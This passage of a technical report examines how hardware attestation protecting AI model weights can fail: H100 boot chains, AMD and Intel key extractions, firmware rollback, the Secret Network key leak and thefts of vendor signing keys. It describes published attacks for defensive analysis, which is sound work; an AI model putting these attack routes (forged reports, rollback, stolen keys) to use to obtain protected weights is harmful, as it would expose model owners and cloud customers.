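NVIDIA derives the H100's attestation key in roughly this way, from a fused secret and firmware measurements. The H100 should therefore resist the kind of fault Buhren's team caused, in which the boot ROM wrongly accepts one key but otherwise works as intended. It would not resist an attack like Fusée Gelée, which takes over the boot ROM itself, if the attacker could then read the fused secret directly. This comparison is an inference from the two designs, and nobody has tested it on an H100.

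AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to give the researchers an official statement. Its security bulletin *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* covers a related attack from the same university on Zen 1 to Zen 3 Ryzen processors. AMD rates the vulnerability as high severity and says the attacker needs specialised hardware and physical access. The attack targeted a TPM implemented in the secure processor's firmware, so a verifier that relies on such a TPM for evidence of a machine's boot state would be exposed too.

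### When can an attacker forge reports elsewhere?

An attacker who breaks a boot ROM may gain control of one chip, that chip's identity secret, or something that works on every chip of the same model. The experiments above produced all three. The consequences for model weights in the right-hand column are inferred from these results.

| What the attacker obtains | Where researchers showed it | Consequence for a model's key |
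|---|---|---|
| Control of one chip's firmware | AMD Zen 2, with debugging forced on | The VM on that machine passes attestation, receives the key and exposes the weights |
| One chip's identity secret | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 | A program on any computer can submit reports in that chip's name |
| A flaw present in every chip of the model | Tegra chips before the X2, and the X2 itself | The attacker can buy another chip and repeat the attack; if the flaw also exposes identity secrets, each chip becomes a source of forged reports |

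An attacker who controls one chip can't forge reports from other machines, but can steal a model that runs on that chip. A company that wanted to steal a model licensed to run in its own building would already have the machine and would need only one copy of the weights.

An identity secret matters more when the attacker has no physical access to the target. Buhren and colleagues describe an administrator who can use a cloud provider's management tools but can't enter its server room. The administrator buys an AMD processor, extracts its endorsement key at home and forges an attestation report for a migration agent, a helper VM that moves confidential VMs between hosts. If the VM's owner accepts the report, the agent receives the key to the VM's exported memory. The administrator doesn't need to exploit a fault in the victim's server or its processor.

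A boot ROM flaw that affects every chip of a model may also expose secrets those chips share. The X2's boot ROM appears to contain up to 63 keys that NVIDIA can assign to device makers for use during production, and every X2 contains the same ROM.

### The H100's boot sequence

Some H100 boards carry a separate security chip, called an external root of trust, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736 controller. An NVIDIA engineer says in the company's developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* that this chip controls the flash memory where the card stores its firmware and is responsible for updating it.

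Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, describes most of what happens inside the GPU. Together with the forum thread, it gives this order:

1. The external chip, if the board has one, starts first and checks the firmware for the Foundation Security Processor.
2. The Foundation Security Processor starts from its own boot ROM inside the GPU and checks the same firmware again.
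3. The driver on the CPU tells it where to find a small loader, and supplies the loader's hash, signature and public key. The Foundation Security Processor checks the loader and starts it.
4. The loader checks and starts the main firmware of the GPU System Processor.
5. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, according to the engineer. The Linux documentation leaves SEC2 out of the sequence.

On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the sequence began in SEC2's boot ROM and the driver had to manage more stages.

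On boards with the external chip, an attacker who wants to run altered firmware from flash has to defeat a check in each of two chips. The Tegra X2 study recommends this kind of redundancy, though within one chip. The external chip would help less against a flaw in how the GPU's boot code handles some other input, similar to Fusée Gelée, which came in over USB rather than from storage. A key release service also can't assume that every board has the chip.

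The external chip has its own identity. According to NVIDIA (2026), its certificates descend from an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA doesn't support certificates from anyone else. The chip can attest to itself and to the contents of the flash memory over a channel separate from the GPU's. A fault in the chip's boot ROM could make that evidence worthless, but shouldn't by itself reveal the GPU's device identity key, which is in the GPU's fuses.

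The forum thread adds to the uncertainty about which boot ROM protects that key. The engineer says a section of the GPU System Processor's firmware signs the attestation messages, whereas Gu and colleagues think SEC2 is more likely to sign them. Until NVIDIA documents the arrangement, a cautious model owner has to treat a fault in the boot code of the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor or SEC2 as a possible route to the key.

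### The public record on data-centre accelerators

NVIDIA states that its Turing and Ampere GPUs, the generations before Hopper, added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware and countermeasures against fault injection. NVIDIA has also patented a circuit in which one part of a chip monitors the voltage of another and raises an alarm if the voltage drops. Buhren and colleagues thought this approach promising, but warned that some voltage disturbances might cause a fault without triggering a given detector. The Tegra researchers expect countermeasures to make successful faults rarer without eliminating them.

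NVIDIA's current threat model also excludes fault injection, because it excludes physical attacks. The earlier white paper distinguished between basic and sophisticated attacks, but it isn't clear which category would include an attack using a cheap microcontroller and two soldered wires.

The 2026 study by Gu and colleagues lists published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, none of which breaks a data-centre GPU's boot ROM or extracts a device identity key. The attacks use electromagnetic emissions, traces left in caches, weak separation between tenants who share a GPU, and code injection. Most assume that the attacker already has direct access to the GPU alongside the victim.

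That is some reassurance, but less than it would be for a chip that many outsiders had examined. Console owners studied Tegra because they had the devices at home and wanted to run their own software on them. The H100's firmware is closed, and an owner who damages a data-centre GPU while experimenting loses far more than the price of a console. Fewer people have therefore had the means and motive to look for a flaw, and a thief who found a working method would have no reason to publish it.

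An attacker may not need to exploit the GPU's boot ROM, because they can obtain the model's key with a forged CPU report, without breaking the GPU at all. Buhren's team extracted endorsement keys, which would allow such a forgery, from every AMD generation they tested. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues studied had EPYC 9634 processors, which are Zen 4, one generation later than the newest that Buhren's team tested.

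## Can outdated or vulnerable firmware still pass attestation?

When a vendor fixes flawed firmware in a new release, the old release keeps its valid vendor signature, because the signature covers the file's bytes and those haven't changed. A chip that checks only the signature will load either release, even if its boot ROM has no faults. Rollback means installing the older release, usually to exploit its known flaw. The server's operator can often do this without opening the case. For example, AMD's security processor loads its firmware from a flash chip on the motherboard, which an operator can rewrite through remote-management tools.

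A patch therefore protects a remote party only if the chip refuses to run the old release or the remote party can tell which release signed the report.

### Version counters and versioned keys

A chip can refuse old firmware by using fuses to record the lowest security version number it will accept. Each release includes its own number in its signed data. Suppose version 3 has a flaw and version 4 fixes it. After the update, the chip blows a fuse to raise its minimum to 4, and the boot ROM then rejects version 3 even though its signature is valid. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so the minimum never goes down.

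The counter has no effect until somebody installs the update, and an operator who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to install it. It also doesn't help if a thief copied the signing key while version 3 was running, because the thief can forge reports on another computer. The counter also stops honest operators from returning to the old release if the new one turns out to be unreliable.

The other defence is to derive the signing key partly from the security version, as with Intel's provisioning certification key or AMD's VCEK. The chip may still load version 3 firmware, but it then signs with its version 3 key, and a verifier that requires version 4 can reject the signature. AMD's earlier design had neither defence.

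### AMD's permanent endorsement key

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert studied Naples, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. Each chip had a fixed endorsement key that certified the other keys used in attestation. A flaw in how the security processor's operating system checked signatures on other firmware let the researchers load modified SEV firmware, which they used to read the private endorsement keys of three processors.

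AMD had already released a fix, but Naples had no rollback protection, so an attacker could replace the patched firmware with an older, vulnerable release and extract the key anyway. The key was also derived from the fused secret alone, so it was the same under every firmware version, and AMD's specification made it valid for the life of the processor. Even if a provider had installed every update, its customers could not know whether somebody had copied the key beforehand.

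SEV let a VM's owner require a minimum version of the SEV programming interface, but the firmware itself did the checking. An attacker who had modified the firmware could make it report any version.

AMD told the researchers that it could also retire old releases by changing a fuse setting so that the boot ROM expected a different firmware-signing key, then signing new releases with that key. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found that the latest ones still used the same signing key as the vulnerable release. Even if AMD had switched signing keys, any endorsement key stolen earlier would have stayed valid.

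An attacker with one stolen endorsement key could imitate SEV on any computer, even one that doesn't support it. In this attack, which the researchers call "Fake SEV", a dishonest cloud provider presents a certificate chain that links the stolen key to AMD's genuine root. The customer checks the chain, sends the VM and then supplies the key to its encrypted disk, which lets the provider read the disk. The study covered ordinary VMs on CPUs, but the same attack would presumably expose any model weights stored on the disk.

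The researchers also suggested a commercial motive. A host can normally save memory by storing identical pages from different VMs only once, but SEV encrypts each VM with its own key, which prevents this. A provider could charge customers for SEV, leave it off and fit more VMs on each server.

### How SEV-SNP's versioned key responds

To fix the design, Buhren and colleagues proposed mixing firmware versions into the endorsement key and having AMD's server issue a certificate for each combination. The VCEK follows the same principle, using the chain of hashes described in the previous section:

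$$s_3 = H(s_4)$$

Suppose again that version 3 has a flaw and version 4 fixes it. An attacker rolls a chip back to version 3, exploits the flaw and reads $s_3$. The attacker can hash it to obtain $s_2$ and $s_1$, but can't run the hash backwards to obtain $s_4$. If the attacker labels a forged report as version 4, the verifier fetches AMD's certificate for that chip at version 4, and the signature doesn't match. The signature does match if the report is labelled as version 3, but a verifier whose minimum is 4 rejects it.

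The chip can also recover from a theft, which a Naples chip could not. When its operator installs version 4, the chip begins signing with a key that the thief doesn't have, even if the thief copied $s_3$ from the same chip.

Version 4 firmware can use the hash chain to calculate the version 3 key, and AMD relies on this during updates. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's certificate service needs time to issue certificates for a new version. In the meantime, a chip that already runs version 4 can keep signing as version 3. The report therefore lists both the current version, which is the firmware running on the chip, and the reported version, whose key signed the report. A verifier should check the reported version against its minimum. If it required version 4 on the day of its release, it could reject machines that had already installed the fix.

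On Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, the security version combines the versions of the security processor's bootloader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the CPU's microcode. Newer processors add a fifth component and change the layout, so a verifier must read the value according to the processor family. It should also compare each component separately, because new microcode doesn't make up for an old bootloader. The latest report format also lists which mitigations are active, so a verifier can distinguish a machine that has applied a fix from one that only runs newer firmware.

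SEV-SNP reports also contain a committed version, below which the platform refuses to roll back. Asad and colleagues point out that a hostile host can still choose an older version above that minimum. On Milan, the minimum may not stop a determined operator. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that the chip's boot ROM has no rollback protection, and the researchers began their attack by running an outdated release. Customers can detect old firmware from the key that signed the report, but only if they use attestation, and the researchers warn that someone in the supply chain could tamper with a server before delivery.

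#### A leaked chip secret

Versioned keys work only while the secret at the top of the chain stays hidden. Anyone who has it can compute the keys for versions 3 and 4, and for any later version AMD might release. Researchers have obtained that secret by disturbing the power supply of AMD processors and, on Milan, by using software alone. A verifier can't exclude an attacker who has the secret by raising its minimum version.

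In January 2026, the researchers reported a way to run their own code on Milan's security processor, and in April they reported extracting the secret. AMD replied on 29 April that no action was necessary, because the attacker must first exploit the earlier flaw, which relied on a vulnerability that AMD had disclosed in 2021.

That reply is reasonable for the earlier flaw alone, since a verifier with a suitable minimum version would reject the vulnerable firmware. It is much weaker when the two flaws are combined. AMD introduced versioned keys to protect customers when an attacker runs old, flawed firmware, so a newer release doesn't protect against an attack that starts from an old release and obtains the keys for all of them.

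### Why verifiers accept old versions

A verifier with a reliable version number still has to decide which versions to refuse. If it refuses every machine without the latest fix, honest customers lose service until they update, and the update may not be available yet.

*How Stuff Gets eXposed* measured this delay for SGX. Each computer manufacturer has to build Intel's new microcode into its own BIOS update. For six common SGX vulnerabilities, manufacturers took almost two months to ship fixes after a flaw became public. Some products had a fix before the announcement, others waited several months, and some never received one. Owners then had to install the updates, which the paper describes as cumbersome for most users.

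CyberLink's film keys leaked because the company chose to keep serving unpatched PCs. Intel made a similar choice for everyone who relied on its attestation service, as it had after SGAxe, and the service might keep approving unpatched machines for months. A customer that refused every machine Intel had marked as out of date could still accept a vulnerable one that Intel hadn't marked yet.

### The Secret Network in 2022

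In 2022 the Secret Network, the blockchain whose validating machines all share one master key, gave a copy of that key to any new machine that passed attestation. This was in effect a key release service open to anyone with a suitable computer.

In August 2022, researchers published AepicLeak, a flaw in Intel processors that exposed enclave signing keys. Affected hardware included an inexpensive, widely available line of PCs, and the attack code was public. Intel's trust update, called a TCB recovery, was still months away.

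| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers report AepicLeak privately to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail researchers confirm that it affects the Secret Network and start notifying the developers |
| 4 October 2022 | The developers freeze registration of new machines |
| 2 November 2022 | Registration reopens for processor types without the flaw |
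| 29 November 2022 | Intel's trust update takes effect, so the network can admit patched machines of the affected types |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for the trust update |

From 9 August to 4 October, anyone could buy a vulnerable PC, follow the network's ordinary set-up instructions and receive an encrypted copy of the master key. SGX.Fail describes doing this, then using AepicLeak on the same machine to read the key while the enclave was decrypting it.

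The researchers obtained the master keys of both the main network and a test network. To prove it, they signed a message with a key derived from the main network's master key. They then disposed of the main network's key material. They also set up a public service that decrypted any transaction a visitor chose, but only on the test network.

The main network's master key could decrypt every private transaction since that version of the blockchain began. A thief couldn't use it to alter the ledger, so users' funds were generally safe, but their financial history could be exposed. The developers began work on a way to change the key, which would protect later transactions. Nothing could make the earlier ones secret again if the old key had leaked.

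#### What the registration freeze could not undo

The freeze stopped new machines from receiving the key but did not affect copies already handed out. An operator who had registered a vulnerable machine before 4 October had an encrypted copy on disk and could extract the key at any later time without contacting the network again. Registering required no special skill, so an ordinary operator might have prepared the attack by accident and could decide to finish it later.

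The developers estimated that 4 per cent of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. The researchers caution that this figure excludes the machines of anyone who deliberately avoided registration. Someone already running a sound machine could use it to prepare a copy of the key for a vulnerable machine without leaving a record on the blockchain.

The network's developers could have barred affected processors from registering in August, without waiting for Intel to act. Intel had published a list of those processors, and when the developers reopened registration in November, they admitted only types that were not on it. The researchers recommend that such services freeze registration automatically as soon as a serious flaw becomes public. Intel moved its trust update forward by more than three months, but the researchers expected popular servers and desktops to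 remain vulnerable until January 2023.

The same problem could affect model weights, though this is an inference from the blockchain case. If a confidential VM saves the model's decryption key to disk in sealed form, a licensee can keep that file and wait for a flaw that lets them unseal it. The model's owner can reduce the risk by having the VM request the key at each start and never store it. The licensee would then have to exploit a flaw while the machine still qualified for the key. That leaves less time for an attack, although a grace period for unpatched machines extends it.

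### How NVIDIA treats old firmware

NVIDIA generates a set of reference values with each driver and VBIOS build, and its verifier uses the set for whichever versions the GPU reports. An old release can therefore match its own reference values, so a match shows that the firmware is authentic but not that it is recent.

Several driver generations have reference values. An undated sample listing on a wiki run by the IETF, an internet standards body, includes H100 driver 535.104.05. Intel's June 2026 guide shows a sample result for a Blackwell GPU with driver 590.48.01. The listing alone doesn't show whether the older version still passes, because NVIDIA can withdraw approval without deleting the reference-value file.

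NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind the reference values for a driver or VBIOS release. According to the *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for NVIDIA's Python software, a revoked status means the release is "no longer usable" and the user must switch to another version. NVIDIA has offered this check for H100 drivers and VBIOS since July 2023. Reference values can also be missing, expired or on hold.

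| Reference values for the reported version | What NVIDIA documents | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Available, with a valid certificate | The verifier compares them with the GPU's measurements | How long NVIDIA keeps approving a release after a newer one appears |
| Certificate on hold | The result includes a warning | Whether the overall result still counts as a pass |
| Certificate revoked | The user must change to an unrevoked version | How soon after finding a flaw NVIDIA revokes |
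| Certificate expired | The user should update to a newer version | Whether NVIDIA ever renews the certificate for an old release |
| Missing | The check fails, and the user should not use that version | Whether NVIDIA removes files to retire old releases |

The expiry and missing-file entries come from the general version of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. In Intel's sample, the certificates for the driver and VBIOS reference values expire in late 2027, so those releases should eventually stop passing attestation even if NVIDIA does nothing. The GPU's own certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so NVIDIA would have to revoke a stolen device identity key rather than wait for its certificate to expire.

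A certificate hold needs the most attention from a model's owner. In the general standard for digital certificates, it is the only form of revocation that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in a verification result, describes a separate warning field for certificates on hold. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also refers to the status in its table of supported combinations. A hold may serve the same purpose as Intel's out-of-date status, giving customers time to move off a release before NVIDIA withdraws it completely. A key release service that reads only the overall result could miss the warning, so it should check that field and have a rule for it.

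#### Does the GPU refuse a downgrade?

According to NVIDIA's compatibility matrix, rollback from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" for customers who use confidential computing on HGX, its line of multi-GPU server boards. NVIDIA doesn't say there whether the hardware blocks the older firmware, through a fuse counter or otherwise, or whether the company just won't support the change. Its earlier Turing and Ampere GPUs included a way to revoke old firmware, so a hardware block is plausible, but a model's owner shouldn't assume that one exists.

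The H100 does seem to have the other defence. Gu and colleagues found that its attestation key changes with the measured firmware. NVIDIA's verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the key's certificate matches the one in the report. Old firmware should therefore be unable to sign with a newer release's key.

It is unclear how much of the firmware affects the key. If a security fix changes a component that isn't among the measured inputs, the key might stay the same after the update, and a key stolen earlier would still work. NVIDIA could settle this by publishing the list of inputs.

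#### Who sets the minimum version

NVIDIA decides which releases can pass by publishing reference values and revoking certificates. The model's owner can be stricter. A verification result lists the exact driver and VBIOS versions, so a key release service can refuse anything below a chosen release, even if NVIDIA still approves it. The owner must also decide which patch levels to accept for the confidential VM's processor. AMD leaves the minimum patch level to the verifier. Intel assigns each patch level a status, and the party releasing the secret decides which statuses to accept.

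An owner can choose a sensible minimum version only after learning that a release is flawed. AepicLeak was public for eight weeks before the Secret Network froze registration, and Intel had known about it for eight months before it became public. AMD asked the Milan researchers to delay publishing their first finding from January to May 2026. Embargoes give vendors time to prepare fixes, but meanwhile customers can't tell that a fully approved machine is vulnerable. Routinely requiring the newest release gives some protection, because vendors sometimes ship a fix before they announce the flaw.

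A verifier also needs current information about which releases NVIDIA has revoked. NVIDIA's online service can include a random number from the verifier in its response, which prevents anyone from replaying an old response that shows a certificate as valid. For sites with no internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. A release that NVIDIA revoked after the last refresh could still pass, and the product page doesn't give a maximum age for the data. If a licensee runs the model on an isolated site and also maintains the cache, the licensee may control how quickly the verifier learns about a revocation. The model's owner would need to set a maximum age and have the key release service refuse requests that rely on older data.

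## Are the chip vendor's keys a single point of failure?

Someone who held NVIDIA's keys could approve anything, whereas a licensee who controls cached revocation data can only keep using an outdated release that NVIDIA once approved. The damage from a theft would depend on which key was stolen, because vendors use separate keys to certify chips, sign firmware, publish reference values and answer queries about revoked certificates. Some vendors also keep records of the secrets inside their chips.

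### What each key could do

The entries below follow from how attestation works. Attackers have demonstrated only some of them.

| Key or record | What its holder could make a verifier believe | Chips affected | Is physical access needed? | Can the vendor replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key that certifies chip identities | A key pair made on any computer belongs to a genuine chip | None directly, but the holder can invent any number of false chips | No | Yes, but genuine chips certified under it need new certificates |
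| Firmware-signing key | A chip running malicious firmware is in an approved state, if that firmware controls the report | Every chip whose boot code accepts the key | Often not, if the holder controls the server's software | Only if the chip has a spare key or a fuse setting for the change |
| Record of device secrets | A forged report comes from a particular real chip | Every chip in the record | No | Not where the secret is in fuses |
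| Reference-value signing key | Flawed or malicious firmware is approved | Every chip of that product | No, but the chip must also accept the firmware | Yes, once verifiers trust the new key |
| Revocation-service key | A revoked certificate is still valid | Every chip whose certificate the service covers | No, but the holder must intercept the verifier's query | Yes |
| Verification-service key | Any report has passed | Every chip whose reports the service checks | No | Yes |
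| Secret shared by a chip family | A forged report comes from a particular real chip, if the holder also has that chip's encrypted secret | The whole family, one chip at a time | Yes, in the case described below | No |

A thief may not need the vendor's root key to certify a fake chip. For the switch trays that connect GPUs in its racks, NVIDIA keeps the root key in one internal service and an intermediate key at its headquarters. Its manufacturing facilities have their own provisioning authorities, which certify each device. The H100's certificate chain also has a Provisioner Certificate directly above the chip's own. If GPU production works the same way, a thief could certify a fake GPU with a key that a factory uses every day.

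NVIDIA signs reference values under a separate certificate hierarchy from the one that certifies devices. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, an NVIDIA guide for networking products, describes an intermediate certificate for each product. Someone who stole one product's key for signing reference values therefore couldn't certify a device, and shouldn't be able to approve firmware for a different product.

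Verifiers can also undermine a well-protected key by skipping a check. The sample revocation query in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* turns off verification of the response's signature and omits the random number that prevents replay. This is convenient for manual testing, but a production verifier that copied the command would have only the network connection as evidence that the answer came from NVIDIA.

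A single deployment usually depends on several of these keys. Cohere's *Security Model* lists what customers must trust when they send prompts to the company's encrypted service. The list includes the CPU vendor's and NVIDIA's hardware and firmware, and Intel Trust Authority, but not Cohere or the cloud provider. Cohere says attestation proves that the vendors' closed-source components are genuine and at a known version, but that customers can't audit them.

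### False identities and malicious firmware

A thief who stole a key that certifies NVIDIA GPUs could forge an attestation report without a GPU. The thief would create a key pair on a laptop, sign a certificate describing it as an H100, and copy approved measurements from NVIDIA's published reference values into the report. The signature, certificate chain and measurements would all pass. A revocation check may not help, because under the usual internet standard a "good" answer means that the issuer hasn't revoked the certificate, but not necessarily that it ever issued one.

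The thief still wouldn't receive the model's decryption key directly, because in the H100's design that key goes to the confidential VM on the CPU. But a dishonest host could connect the imitation GPU to a genuine VM. The approved software in the VM would accept the GPU, negotiate session keys with it and send it the weights. With a stolen Intel or AMD certifying key, a thief could forge the VM's report, add a report from any genuine GPU and collect the model's key. Both attacks are inferences, and nobody has reported either.

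To misuse a firmware-signing key, its holder needs a genuine chip, because the key can't create new chip identities. The holder also needs malicious firmware that works and a way to load it onto the chip. Loading it may not require opening the server. Gu and colleagues include in their threat model a hostile host that rewrites the card's VBIOS or updates its firmware.

The malicious firmware has a valid signature, so secure boot lets it run. Measured boot is a separate obstacle. If an earlier, honest stage records the firmware's hash, the hash won't match any reference value and the chip will fail attestation. The thief can avoid this in three ways:

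- sign a stage that runs early enough to control the measurements
- use the firmware to read the chip's fused identity secret, then forge reports elsewhere
- also steal the reference-value key and approve the malicious firmware's real hash

The value of a firmware signature therefore depends on which stage it covers. If only SEC2 can read the H100's device identity key, as Gu and colleagues believe, malicious firmware on another of the GPU's processors might control the GPU but be unable to copy its identity. The weights would still be at risk if that GPU passed attestation.

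A stolen firmware-signing key can also be harder to recover from than a stolen certifying key. If a certifying key is stolen, verifiers can stop accepting it, and the vendor can certify its genuine chips under a new one. But the chip itself checks firmware signatures, often against a value in its boot ROM or fuses. Unless the vendor provided a way to change that value, chips already sold will keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen key.

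### Records of device secrets

Intel keeps its copies of SGX processors' provisioning secrets in a hardware security module (HSM) in a protected data centre, according to older Intel documentation described in heise online's German news report *Intel encryption technology SGX*. An HSM is designed to use keys without revealing them.

Intel says it removes all traces of the Root Seal Key, the secret behind enclaves' sealing keys, once the factory has burned it into the processor. Intel needs the provisioning secret to issue certificates, but it doesn't need the Root Seal Key for that.

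Anyone who obtained the provisioning records could compute the attestation keys of real processors without touching the processors. They could then impersonate an enrolled chip to a model owner who accepts only enrolled chips, which someone with only a certifying key could not do.

AMD probably holds something similar. Its server issues certificates for a chip's VCEK at each patch level, and there are too many possible levels to calculate every certificate in advance. AMD more likely keeps a secret for each chip and derives the keys when it needs them.

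The situation is less clear for NVIDIA. The company says that the GPU's private signing key, fused at manufacture, is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* makes a stronger claim about GB200 switch systems, saying that only the attesting devices hold their private identity keys. NVIDIA does not explain in either statement where the GPU key was generated or whether factory equipment handled it before it was fused.

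The product terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing list a "device unique identity key pair" among the GPU information the company may collect. A key pair includes the private key, and collecting that would contradict the other statements. NVIDIA's documentation for its reference-value service says it collects the device's unique identity and its certificates, so the terms are more likely to be badly worded than to describe a store of private keys. A model's owner could ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing that it does not store the private keys.

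### The Gemini Lake key

Vendors also hide secrets inside the chips. A determined attacker can open a chip and read its fuses with an electron microscope, so Intel encrypts a processor's fused SGX secrets before storing them. The processor decrypts them with the Global Wrapping Key, which is built into its circuitry.

In August 2024 Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, said he had extracted both SGX root secrets from a low-cost Intel processor, but he had only their encrypted forms. Intel (2024) replied that an attacker would still have to break the encryption, and that the result would apply only to that individual machine.

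Lauverjat agreed in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that the encrypted secrets were useless by themselves. He was writing for Mithril Security, a company that had built an AI product on SGX. He warned that the owner can't change fused secrets, so anyone who had already copied the encrypted values could keep them. He also warned that the wrapping key is the same in every chip made from the same manufacturing mask, whereas the fused secrets differ from chip to chip. Reading the wrapping key out of the circuitry would be extremely expensive, he wrote, so a software vulnerability was the more realistic threat.

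On 31 March 2026 a researcher from the same company posted that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel (2026) confirms that this key decrypts the device-specific SGX key. Combined with the 2024 result, which lacked the wrapping key, it lets an attacker recover a chip's provisioning secret, derive its attestation keys and forge SGX reports in its name. Nobody has published such a forgery for Gemini Lake. To attack another chip, an attacker would need only that chip's encrypted secrets, because the wrapping key would be the same.

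According to Intel, the problem affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh processors, sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron J and N models. TDX is unaffected. Intel says the researchers had physical access to machines that lacked current security fixes and whose manufacturer had left a recommended write protection off. They used flaws dating back as far as 2017 to put the processor in an unlocked debugging state.

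Intel advises manufacturers and owners to install the fixes and complete the manufacturing settings. This protects an owner from someone who briefly gets hold of the machine. It does little for a remote verifier whose adversary is the owner, because the adversary can look for a badly configured machine to buy.

Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke the affected processors if their attestation were ever completely compromised. Intel first announced a milder step on its forum, "informational changes" that make its certification service refer to an updated security advisory for one of the two affected processor versions. A key release service would have to read that reference and decide what to do. For model weights, the simplest course is to refuse these processors, which are small PC chips that do not support the confidential VMs an H100 needs.

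#### Other shared keys

Positive Technologies had already described a comparable secret in Intel's management engine, a separate security subsystem with its own fuses. Its *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* reports that one such key covers an entire chipset generation or processor microarchitecture, and that the researchers extracted it through a hardware flaw that Intel can correct only in new designs. As with AMD's Milan processors, raising the security version no longer helps once an attacker has the decrypted fuses.

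heise online reports that the United States put Positive Technologies, the source of these findings, on an embargo list in 2021 and accuses it of supporting Russian intelligence services. Intel nevertheless responded to the technical claims about SGX and mainly disputed their practical importance.

NVIDIA hasn't disclosed whether a shared key protects the identity secrets in its data-centre GPUs. If one does, a thief who obtained it would still need each GPU's encrypted secret.

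### What earlier thefts exposed

The best precedent for a stolen record of device secrets is the 2011 intrusion at RSA, a security company. RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that displayed a new login code about every minute. Each token calculated its codes from a secret seed, and RSA kept copies of the seeds. In March 2011 RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information about SecurID. In June it confirmed that attackers had used this information against Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor, and it offered many customers replacement tokens.

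The thieves could calculate a token's codes without the token, just as someone with Intel's provisioning records could calculate a processor's keys. The theft didn't give them users' PINs, and they still had to work out which token belonged to whom. Around 40 million tokens were in use. Replacing one meant posting a small device to its owner, which is far easier than replacing the processors in a data centre.

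A theft from NVIDIA was less serious for attestation. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal data from the company, and it later published two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates with their private keys. NVIDIA had used these to sign Windows software, and both had expired years earlier. Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, under a rule meant to keep old hardware working. Criminals soon used the certificates to sign malware.

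Public accounts of the leak don't describe a key that signs GPU firmware or certifies device identities. But the incident shows that expiry dates protect only systems that enforce them, and that intruders gained access to private keys at the company that now certifies AI accelerators.

The closest precedent for a stolen firmware-signing key came from the computer maker MSI. An extortion group stole MSI's data in 2023 and published it when the company didn't pay. In the leaked data, Binarly, a firmware security company, found private Intel Boot Guard keys covering 116 MSI products and firmware image-signing keys for 57. Boot Guard checks a computer's first firmware before running it. The manufacturer generates its own key and fuses a hash of the public half into the machine, so the machine will keep trusting that key.

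Someone with a leaked key could sign malicious start-up firmware for the affected models, but would still have to get it onto the computer. As Intel pointed out, the leak didn't include Intel's own signing keys. It didn't expose any processor's attestation key either. Binarly found that some of the leaked Boot Guard keys also worked on products from other companies. A server's security can therefore depend on keys held by companies other than its chip vendors.

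Microsoft's 2023 email breach is the nearest match for a stolen verification-service key. Attackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained a private key that signed login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft's software validated tokens, its business email service also accepted tokens signed with that key. The attackers forged tokens and read the mail of more than 20 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, without needing passwords or breaking the cryptography.

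Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in 2021. A US government review board reported in 2024 that the company still didn't know how the attackers had obtained it. The State Department discovered the intrusion from unusual entries in its mail logs.

Services such as Intel Trust Authority and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service also return signed tokens. By analogy, somebody who stole the token-signing key could send a key release service a validly signed token saying that a machine that doesn't exist had passed attestation. The theft wouldn't expose any chip's secrets, and the provider could replace the key quickly once it knew. Finding out might take much longer, because the provider would have no record of the forged tokens, and somebody would have to compare the tokens received with its records to notice.

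### AMD's weak microcode check

An attacker can sometimes do what a vendor's key allows without stealing the key. AMD processors accept only microcode updates signed by AMD. Each update includes the public key needed to check the signature, and the processor confirms that this key is AMD's by comparing its fingerprint with a built-in value.

In 2025 researchers at Google disclosed a flaw in that comparison, CVE-2024-56161. The processors calculated the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, an algorithm for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can construct another input that produces the same result, so AES-CMAC isn't a safe substitute for a hash function. AMD had used the same key in all its processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4, and that key was an example printed in a public standards document.

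The researchers made a different public key that had the same fingerprint and whose private key they could work out. The processors then accepted microcode signed with that private key. As a harmless demonstration, the researchers changed the random-number instruction so that it always returned 4.

AMD acknowledged that malicious microcode could defeat SEV's protection of a confidential VM. An attacker needed administrator control of the host, which a cloud provider's staff may have, but no physical access. AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024, before the public announcement in February 2025. SEV-SNP users can check through attestation that a machine has the fix. AMD later added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors.

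The attack did not use AMD's private key, so storing the key in an HSM would not have prevented it. The flaw let attackers sign firmware for several generations of chips, but it did not let them certify false identities. It was also easier to fix than the leak of MSI's keys, because AMD could change the faulty check through an update.

### Court orders and insiders

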